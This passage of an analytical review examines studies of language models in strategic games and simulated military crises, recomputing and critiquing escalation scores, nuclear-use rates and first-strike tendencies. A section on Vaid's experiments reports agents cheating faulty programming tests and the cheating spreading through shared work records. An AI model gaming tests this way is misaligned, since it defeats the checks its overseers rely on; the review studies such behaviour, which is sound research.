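| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
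| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All games | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

These rates do not measure escalation spirals, which cannot happen in this game because its only hostile move ends play before anyone can respond. Also, 51 of the 52 baseline wars began in period 1, when there was no earlier move to react to. Of the 29 games that were still peaceful after period 1, 28 stayed peaceful to the end.

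The experiment measures willingness to strike first, and its rules encourage that. Within a single period, attacking is the better choice whatever the other agent does. The prompt also didn't specify whether agents receive the payoff for peace once or in every period, and if they receive it only once, an agent gains nothing by waiting. GPT-5's stated reasoning was that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Jervis expected even peaceful states to strike first under these conditions.

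Adding a third agent raises the share of games with war from 65% to 81.3%, which Chupilkin takes as support for the view that a world with more powers is less stable. Some of the rise is arithmetic, because a third agent is one more agent that might attack, even if none becomes more aggressive. Suppose the agents choose independently. In the two-agent baseline, 35% of games stay peaceful, so each agent holds back with probability $\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$. Three agents would then all hold back in about 21% of games, which gives war in 79%. On this calculation, having one more agent that might attack accounts for all but about 2 percentage points of the rise.

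That calculation is too simple, however, because it pools a model that never attacked in the baseline with three that usually did. Calculating separately for each model gives predicted war rates of 99% for GPT-5, 97% for Gemini, 88% for GPT-5 Mini and 0% for Sonnet, or 71% overall. The actual rate was about ten points higher, mostly because Sonnet went from no wars to six in 20 games. The share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49% in the baseline to 62% in the games with three agents. Adding a third agent therefore seems to make models more likely to attack, but the evidence depends heavily on six games played by one model.

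Telling the models when the game would end had the largest effect. All 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in period 1, and even Sonnet attacked in every game. Reasoning backward from the last period leads to this result, and Gemini's written reasoning worked back from period 10 to period 1. The argument is a standard textbook example, so the models may have recalled it rather than worked it out, but the danger for someone who deploys agents is the same either way.

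The war rate fell to 42.5% when agents could exchange messages, which Chupilkin attributes to signalling and reciprocity. But agents could read each other's messages only from period 2 onwards, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in period 1, so the drop came before any agent had read a message. Perhaps the mere mention of a message channel made the game look more cooperative, or the agents expected to coordinate later. Among games that got through period 1, 46 of 47 stayed peaceful with messages and 28 of 29 without, so reading the messages could have prevented few wars.

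### How long does a quarrel last?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can respond to a defection in the next round, so trusting the other player is less risky. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports 15-round games in which agents exchanged messages and did not know which round was the last. Average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95% through the final round. The prompts and rules differ from Chupilkin's in several ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a high rate of first strikes may be due in large part to a rule that makes the first strike final.

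Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, studied what happens after a defection. They ran seven tournaments in which language models, all now old, played against tit-for-tat and other classic strategies. Each match had a fixed probability, given in the prompt, of ending after each round. Strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase.

For each model, the researchers recorded how often it cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. The table shows the results of the final tournament, in which three language models played against each other, against a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy, and against a random player. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the average number of rounds two copies of a model would take to return to cooperating with each other after one defects by mistake.

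| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting the other | Cooperates after both defected | Rounds to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 40% | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 16% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 15% | 49 |

For comparison, two tit-for-tat players that forgive one defection in three need three rounds to end a quarrel. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact numbers, because the rates are averages over very different opponents and the models could see more than one past round. Also, no match lasted longer than 30 rounds, so a quarrel between two copies of Gemini would usually have continued until the match ended.

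A generous player becomes exploitable if it forgives exploitation more than one time in three, and Claude 3 Haiku forgave nearly twice that often. It still finished with five copies, just behind Gemini and the inferring program, with six each, and ahead of GPT-4o mini, with three. Forgiveness therefore hurt it little against these opponents, though it might have hurt more in a population with more exploiters.

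The models also responded differently to the chance that a match would end soon. When the chance of a match ending after any given round rose from 10% to 25% and then 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 85% to 77% and then 2%, while GPT-4o mini's went from 88% to 87% and then 96%. In theory, Gemini was right to almost stop cooperating at 75%, because cooperation needs at least a two-in-three chance of another round and the chance was only 25%. GPT-4o mini died out in that tournament.

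Gemini's rate of forgiving exploitation rose from 3% to 11% in a tournament where Payne and Alloui-Cros kept reintroducing a random player. They see this as further adaptation and describe it as learning to tolerate noise. A different mix of opponents is a simpler explanation, because each model saw only the history of its current match and couldn't know that the population had changed.

Newer models may have become more alike in one respect, since all four of Chupilkin's models attacked when they knew when the game would end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models across companies and generations and reached a similar conclusion. Its tests included opponents with fixed strategies, so that every model faced the same behaviour. If the finding holds up, knowing that an agent runs on a recent model will help forecasters predict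 what it does in a last round, but they will still need to know which model it is to predict how it treats a partner it expects to meet again.

### Spreading is different from getting worse

Agents in the prisoner's dilemma can keep retaliating against each other, but their retaliation can't become more severe because there is only one way to defect. Bad behaviour can also spread to more agents without getting worse from one agent to the next. Vaid (2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments on cheating, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

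The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and their instructions forbade workarounds. An agent could be honest and either submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a test across models, Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the fault in all 84 cases.

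Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one permanent cheater in each. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, when the honest agents planted alongside the cheater stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

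Vaid scored every submission as cheating or not cheating, so the results show how far cheating spread but not whether later cheats were worse than earlier ones. The mechanism also differs from an escalation spiral, because the planted cheater did nothing to its neighbours that called for retaliation, and they copied it. The spread is more like an epidemic, which grows as long as each case causes more than one new case and stops, at the latest, when there is nobody left to infect.

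Spread could still tip a stable situation into a spiral by increasing the number of agents that respond. Suppose a company's network-defence agents share a log, and one of them blocks a whole range of a rival's addresses. If the log records this as a success, others might copy it without having faced any provocation themselves. If each agent responds to the sum of the others' hostility, enough extra responders can make a stable group escalate even though no single agent has become more aggressive. (Whether defence agents would copy each other as readily as Vaid's programmers did is untested in these experiments.)

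If they would, the timing of an objection matters a great deal. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat carried no label, but 82% did when the record had already marked it as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats from the start, about a third of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated. A supervisor who wants to stop an aggressive tactic from spreading would do better to object before it is recorded as a success, and perhaps to keep it out of the record altogether, a remedy that Vaid proposes for future tests.

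## How far did language models escalate in simulated crises?

Rivera and colleagues quantified how language models behave as military planners, which earlier research had only described. They ran their eight-nation game with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and the base version of GPT-4, starting from one of three situations: no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each model played each situation ten times, for a total of 150 games. Developers have long since replaced all five models, so the results describe only older models, but escalation is still hard to measure.

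Even the situation without a conflict was tense. The prompt described Orange as wanting to expand to its historic borders "by all available means" and Red as refusing to accept Pink's independence.

### Scoring a day of moves

Rivera and colleagues sorted the 27 actions into six groups, numbered from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most severe), and gave each action in group $x$ a score of $2^x - 4$. The models saw neither the groups nor the scores.

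| Group | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 | Negotiating a trade agreement |
| Status quo | 0 | Sending a message |
| Posturing | 4 | Forming an alliance |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 | Publicly criticising another nation |
| Violent escalation | 28 | Blockading basic supplies |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 | A tactical nuclear strike |

A nation's score for a day is the sum of the scores for its actions, and the game's score for that day is the average across the eight nations. In one game that began with Orange invading Purple, GPT-4 played Green. In one turn it built up Green's forces (4), formed an alliance with Blue (4), negotiated a trade agreement with Yellow (−2) and sent Orange a message condemning the attack (0), which gave Green a score of 6. If GPT-4 had delivered the same condemnation through the "publicly criticise" action, Green's score would have been 18.

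A nuclear strike adds 60 points to one nation's score and 7.5 to the game's average score. Five non-violent escalations add the same amount, so a day on which five nations each criticise a neighbour scores as high as a day on which one nation launches a nuclear attack and the others do nothing.

This problem affects the actual results. Multiplying the average number of actions per game by their scores reveals where each model's average came from in the games without an initial conflict:

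| Model | Posturing minus de-escalation | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear escalation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 base | 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.9 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Claude 2 | 3.7 | 1.1 | under 0.1 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 4.4 |

GPT-4's average score is more than twice Llama-2-Chat's. Yet GPT-4 took no violent or nuclear action in any of these ten games, while Llama-2-Chat averaged six violent actions per game and launched four nuclear strikes in total. Ranking the two models by score would therefore wrongly identify GPT-4 as the more dangerous one.

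### What the eight nations did

In the games without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 on the first day to 26.02 on the last, an increase of 156%. (Rivera and colleagues give the increase as 256%, but that is the final score as a percentage of the first.) The other three models trained on human feedback all ended below 6. GPT-4's score rose from 4.85 to 10.80 by day 8 but fell back to 5.75 by day 14.

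The average escalation score ended higher than it began in all 15 combinations of model and situation, but most of the increases were small enough to be due to chance. Every average was also positive on day 1, which Rivera and colleagues see as an initial tendency to escalate. I think that is weak evidence, because forming an alliance raises the score more than making a trade agreement lowers it, so a nation that does both on the same day scores +2.

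In several games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than 50% from one day to the next, which the averages don't show. Rivera and colleagues found no easy way to predict these jumps. Claude 2 had far fewer. Some jumps may have been less dramatic than they look. If a game's average score per nation is 8, a 50% increase takes 32 more points across the eight nations, and three extra public criticisms add 36.

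Military strength grew steadily for every model in every situation, even though nations could disarm and doing so improved their reputation and stability. Rivera and colleagues call this an arms-race dynamic and suspect that the models equated more weapons with more security. But the rules also made weapons cheap. A unit of military capacity cost 0.1% of a nation's GDP, while one trade agreement raised GDP by 2%. Growth alone also doesn't prove that there was a race. In Richardson's equations, a country may arm because its rival does or because of a standing grievance. To tell these apart, researchers would need to check whether nations armed faster after their rivals had armed.

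GPT-3.5 launched 29 nuclear strikes in 30 games. These were a tiny share of its actions, because each game contains hundreds, and the averages don't show whether the strikes were concentrated in a few games. Llama-2-Chat launched 11 in 30 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in a combined 60 games.

Rivera and colleagues also tested seven changes to the prompt on three of the models. For example, they removed the nations' goals or told the model that everything was a simulation. None of the changes significantly affected any model's average score. But GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions when its nations had no goals, so here too the average didn't reflect the most important difference.

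In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reused the design of an earlier wargame study and added two simple, non-technical interventions, which substantially reduced escalation throughout the game. But in another 2025 study, described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), 12 later models still took catastrophic actions without being told to.

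### A nuclear crisis between two players

Payne's tournament, published in February 2026, used newer models and started much closer to war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads but only 16 army divisions, and State Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. The prompt also described Alpha's leader as cautious and worried about looking weak, and Beta's as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Since every model played both roles, these personalities can't explain all the differences between models, but they may have made the games more dramatic.

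Each turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assesses the situation, the opponent and its own abilities. In the forecast phase, it predicts the opponent's next move. In the decision phase, it announces a move, chooses its actual move, which may be different, and explains how the choice fits the forecast. The software passes the text of each phase to the next, so the model writes its assessment before it picks an action. Both players move at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's move until the next turn.

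The models chose from the 30 rungs of Payne's ladder, which they saw as descriptions without numbers. After each turn, the software compared the two players' levels and shifted territory towards the player with the higher one, in proportion to the gap. A player whose lead reached 5 points won outright, and otherwise whoever was ahead at the end won. In 18 of the 21 games, accidents added to the escalation when the software raised a move above the level that the player had chosen. This happened 46 times in all.

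The table shows how often each model reached four levels. Each model has 14 records, because its game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical nuclear level (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Claude reached the strategic level most often but always stopped at 850, where a player threatens the opponent's major cities. The differences at the tactical level are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.2's result was 9 out of 14, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 87%, a range that includes the other two models' results.

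Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on turn 4 of a scenario with a warning of an imminent enemy first strike. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars resulted from the accidents mentioned earlier. Its choice of 950 was one rung below the top, where any accident leads to all-out war, so the risk was at least 5%. Its choice of 725 was three rungs below the top, where only the largest accident the rules allow could lead to all-out war. GPT-5.2 had described the 725 attack as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident turned it into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

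### What does the 95% figure count?

Much of the attention went to a 95% figure, which sources describe differently. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to signalling in its headline, but later quotes Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use. According to Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), "almost all" games involved battlefield nuclear weapons.

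In one passage of the original paper, Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and in another that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. Each figure corresponds to 20 of the 21 games.

The figure for tactical use may include games in which no nuclear strike took place. Payne counted every game in which a player reached 450, the rung for a tactical nuclear strike, or any higher rung. But two of the higher rungs, 850 and 950, are threats, which a player can make without having fired anything. In the appendix, Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat although the nuclear threshold had not been crossed. If these are the only cases, at most three of the 20 games were counted because of a threat alone, so at least 17 games (81% of all games) involved a nuclear strike.

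| What happened | Games out of 21 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling | 21 | 100% |
| Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling | 20 | 95% |
| At least one side reached 450 or higher | 20 | 95% |
| At least one side carried out a nuclear strike | 17 to 20 | 81–95% |
| At least one side reached 850 or higher | 16 | 76% |
| Both sides reached 450 or higher | 12 | 57% |

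The last row follows from the results by model, which contain 32 records at 450 or higher across 20 games, so 12 games must have two each. The only game that stayed below 450 was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

Axios' wording may therefore be slightly too strong. The King's College headline is correct, but it omits the more serious finding that nuclear strikes happened in at least four games out of five. Some of these strikes may have been accidents, since Payne's threshold counts include moves that the accident rule had raised.

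### Did deadlines cause the escalation?

Nine of Payne's games had no time limit except a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, depending on the scenario, and the side that held more territory at that point won.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median highest level was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached 450 in one of six records without a deadline and in all eight with one. If the records were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

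Claude's median was around 850 in both groups, but its record went from six wins and no losses to two wins and four losses, three of them to GPT-5.2.

This fits what theory predicts about a known last round and resembles Chupilkin's finding that every model attacked when the game had a known endpoint. On the final turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. The 40-turn maximum may have had a similar effect, since Claude jumped to 850 on turn 40 of one game that had no other deadline.

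But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without, as Payne acknowledges. The games without a deadline were about a test of alliance leadership or a rising power challenging a declining one. Two of the four deadline scenarios were about survival, and their prompts came close to encouraging nuclear use. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The other included a reminder of the nuclear taboo but also the statement that "all options must be considered". A model that took these prompts at face value might have used nuclear weapons even without a deadline.

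The timing also suggests that deadlines weren't the whole cause. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early. In the first-strike scenario, which allowed 15 turns, Gemini chose all-out war on turn 4, and GPT-5.2 reached it by accident on turn 5.

The best evidence for a real deadline effect comes from the mineral deposits scenario, because nobody's survival was at stake there. GPT-5.2's highest levels in that scenario were between 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in its games without a deadline. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the software did not enforce the deadline and GPT-5.2 de-escalated, but gives no figures for them. Deadlines probably make GPT-5.2 more aggressive, but we can't tell from these games how much of the rise from 175 to 900 they caused.

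A cleaner test would run the same scenario many times, with and without a sentence about a deadline. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) uses this kind of design, adding framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios, repeating every question and shuffling the order of the answers.

### Why did nobody make a concession?

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose one in any of the 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models did 45 times, about 7% of their choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but they never offered the opponent anything, not even a ceasefire.

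Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The game's rules make it less puzzling. Territory goes to the player with the higher level, so a player who backs down while the other presses on moves closer to defeat. Players also can't negotiate an end to the crisis, so they have nothing to gain from a compromise. These rules explain the lack of withdrawals better than the lack of gestures. Choosing the symbolic gesture (−5) over a return to the starting positions (0) would hardly have changed the gap between the players, so a player who did so would have lost almost no territory.

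Models propose peace in some games that allow it. In *Age of LLM* (2026), newer models, including Gemini Flash 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, fought duels with conventional and nuclear weapons. Opponents accepted one of their 14 peace proposals and three of their 46 ceasefire proposals. Three of their 59 ultimatums succeeded, and each of those won the match for the model that issued it.

The scoring explains much of this reluctance to make peace. A win is worth three points, and a peace agreement gives each side one. If a loss is worth nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning, and both players can be in that position at once. Fearon's argument that there should almost always be a settlement both sides prefer to war depends on war being destructive. The game lacks this usual reason to settle, because fighting until someone wins produces three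 points in total and peace produces only two.

### Other rules and newer models

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found much less escalation in a game with looser rules. They gave AI players control of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list.

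In the first version, the states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance in its favour. The states again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

Each version had only a few runs, so this result is tentative and needs follow-up. It is consistent with GPT-3.5 taking fewer violent and nuclear actions when Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals. It also means that Payne's rates shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the models, because measuring success only by territory gave the players a goal, much as the last version gave Red one.

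How a crisis is framed affects newer models too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a multi-round game about sovereignty over Greenland. All eight escalated in a larger share of rounds when the prompt emphasised coercion, and emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation. But only four actions count as escalation in the game: military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric and withdrawal from the alliance. None is an attack, so the results can't show whether these models would use nuclear weapons less readily than the ones Payne tested.

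## Do models choose force more often than human experts, and do they choose consistently?

Payne's tournament had no human players, so its results can't show whether people under the same rules would have stayed below the nuclear threshold. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that early attempts by the US military to replace human wargame players with computer models made play more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use. The paper then compares language models with human experts directly.

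### 214 experts in the Taiwan Strait

Their game takes place in 2026, when a US carrier strike group meets many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The players, 214 national security experts in 48 teams, advised the US president. In the first move, they recommended when American forces could open fire and how they could use a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the teams planned a response. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's stance between teams. A team's choices in the first move did not change the situation or the options in the second.

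GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models, played 80 simulated games each. In each game, a single model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team and then the team's choices. Its instructions were to model human players accurately, so the experiment tested how well it imitates experts. Its own recommendations may differ from the choices it wrote for the team.

| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
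|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (out of 21) chosen about as often as by humans | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

"About as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant. That is a lenient standard, because with 48 teams, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Still, the human teams, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all changed their choices depending on whether China wanted to escalate, but not on the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training.

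Only some of the specific differences between the models and the humans point towards more force. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the humans to favour holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. In the second move, all three increased defence production more often than the humans did. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to call up reserves or start a draft, GPT-4 to gather intelligence at home, and GPT-4o to use special forces.

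Whether a model looked more aggressive than people depended on how long a discussion between simulated experts it wrote first. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggression as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. Longer discussions raised this measure towards the human level for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and tended to push it above that level for GPT-4o. But the discussions were poor, because the simulated experts made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate.

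When Lamparth and colleagues described every expert on a simulated team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", they found no statistically significant change in either move for any model. A government that used such simulations to learn how a hawkish or dovish cabinet would respond could therefore get the same answer for both.

The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, to limit damage to the ships and to avoid escalation. Adding them to the prompt made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often. The model may have put the first priority far above the third, which is a defensible but dangerous reading of the instructions.

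### GPT-4 against a committee of nine

In a game at George Mason University in December 2023, people were more aggressive than GPT-4. Nine national security specialists played senior US officials, and GPT-4 separately played the same nine roles (Jaffer and Jones, 2024, *Artificial Instinct*). The organisers adapted the scenario from one by the Stanford group behind the 214-expert game. University staff played China and responded separately to the human team and the GPT-4 team.

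When Chinese ships surrounded a disabled American destroyer, the human committee authorised lethal force if necessary to reach it, but GPT-4 allowed only defensive action. Later the humans threatened to escort merchant ships through a Chinese blockade, ordered a cyber operation against Chinese jamming and imposed sweeping sanctions. GPT-4 relied on diplomacy, better cyber defences and a few limited sanctions.

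China backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 it invaded Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of islands held by Taiwan. GPT-4 chose less force than the humans but ended up in the larger conflict, as Jervis's deterrence model predicts when the opponent is ambitious. In the last turn, after the humans had decided not to defend the islands, GPT-4 recommended preparing a rapid military response near them. The staff who played China said this came too late to change their impression that GPT-4 was unwilling to fight.

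This is one game, and its design may have favoured the humans. The China team was made up of Americans, who may have expected Beijing to react as they would. The team was also not fully separated from the human committee's meetings, so it may have known more about the humans' resolve than it could tell from their moves.

As an adviser, GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans and a public communications strategy that the humans had not thought of. They said afterwards that they might well have adopted them. But GPT-4 left parts of the questionnaires blank. At the start, for example, it ranked the goals of only four of its nine officials.

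*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a later George Mason game, held in November 2025, in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO military representatives in an Arctic crisis. The model applied steady pressure but stayed below open conflict and never made a nuclear threat. Specialists on Russia found it more measured than the Kremlin. However, the prompt explicitly penalized escalation, and no human team played Russia for comparison.

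### What makes a model favour intervention?

Wargames contain so many details that it's hard to tell which ones influenced a decision. A conjoint experiment solves this by giving respondents many versions of one text, each with a different combination of facts, and measuring how much each fact changes their answers. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) used this method on GPT-4o mini before running the attack-or-wait games. The model played a national leader and rated its willingness to intervene from 0 to 100.

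Each of the five scenarios had seven facts that could each take two values, which made 128 versions per scenario. Chupilkin ran every version 100 times, which produced 64,000 answers. The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50.

| Fact | Low value | High value | Change in score from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
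| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
| Own military deaths | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% of GDP or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

Domestic support and good odds together add 48 points, while the four costs together subtract 29. Chupilkin is concerned that civilian deaths have the smallest effect of the four costs. But the two values for civilian deaths can differ by as little as a factor of two, while those for military deaths differ by at least a factor of ten. A wider gap in civilian deaths might have had a larger effect.

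Costs also lowered the score more when domestic support was high, whereas human leaders are commonly thought to worry less about costs when the public is behind them. The experiment had no human respondents, so it could not confirm this contrast. The larger drop may also be partly because scores without domestic support were already low and had less room to fall.

When Chupilkin tested five models on one of the scenarios, the average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chupilkin's description of the main influences as remarkably consistent across models seems too strong, because no fact moved GPT-4o's average by more than about 2 points, and better odds of victory made Claude 3.5 Sonnet less willing to intervene.

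### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* has the largest set of answers, and they come from newer models. Researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, then turned them into 9,514 prompts by filling in different countries and adding sentences. Eight models answered every prompt five times between July and October 2026, giving about 380,000 responses.

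Half of the scenarios (76) are about escalation. In one, conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model advises the country and picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

| Model | No escalation | Conventional threat or use | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five runs agree |
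|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 45% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 42% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 39% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 48% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 29% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 45% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 50% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 36% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |

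The share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Averaged over the eight models, about 14% of answers were nuclear threats and 0.7% were nuclear use. A program picking options at random would have chosen nuclear use 20% of the time.

Combining nuclear threats and nuclear use in one rate can hide how often a model recommends a strike. GPT-5.2 has a higher combined rate than Gemini, but nearly all of its nuclear answers are threats, while about one in seven of Gemini's is a strike. Gemini also recommended no escalation at all more often than any other model. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) cautions against treating the results as a ranking of models for nuclear decision support.

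A model's answers about escalation also don't reliably predict its answers to other nuclear questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the less forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control 54% of the time. Only two of the other seven models, GLM and Gemini, declined more often, at about 70%. But when asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, all eight models advised against it in at least 99% of answers.

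A fixed list of options can also force a model into a choice it would not otherwise make. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Those answers mostly combined the existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

### Does it matter which country asks?

The share of nuclear threats and use depended heavily on which country a model advised, even when the rest of the scenario was identical. It was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan, 17% for Russia and France, 14% for the United Kingdom, 12% for China, 11% for India and Israel, and 10% for the United States. GLM's share was 55% for North Korea and 13% for the United States. Claude was the only model that chose nuclear options most often for Pakistan.

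This may reflect differences in national doctrine rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so an adviser familiar with its doctrine might reasonably suggest such threats more often. The researchers closely read a small sample of answers, and a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model that relies on a country's past policy may give poor advice to a leader who wants to change that policy.

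An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers seems to show the opposite. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested eight models of the GPT-4o generation on 400 scenarios covering military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight gave more escalatory advice to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to China and Russia. The models also differed from each other. For instance, the smaller version of Llama tended to escalate, while the larger one tended to de-escalate.

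The two results may be compatible, because CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* describes the earlier benchmark as a test of conventional escalation. A country with strong conventional forces can escalate without making nuclear threats, and a weaker one may have little else to threaten with. But the models and scenarios also differed. Comparing how often the newer models recommend conventional force to each country would help settle whether the results are compatible.

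Adding sentences to the scenarios had a smaller effect than the choice of country. In one version of each scenario, the researchers added that the situation threatened the country's survival and that some people were advocating a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear options rose from 16% to 24% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 17% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 25% for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

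The increase of 8 percentage points means that DeepSeek chose nuclear options about 50% more often. Because the two sentences always appeared together, it's unclear whether the threat to survival or the mention of a strike caused the increase. In another version, the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, and only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

### The same question five times

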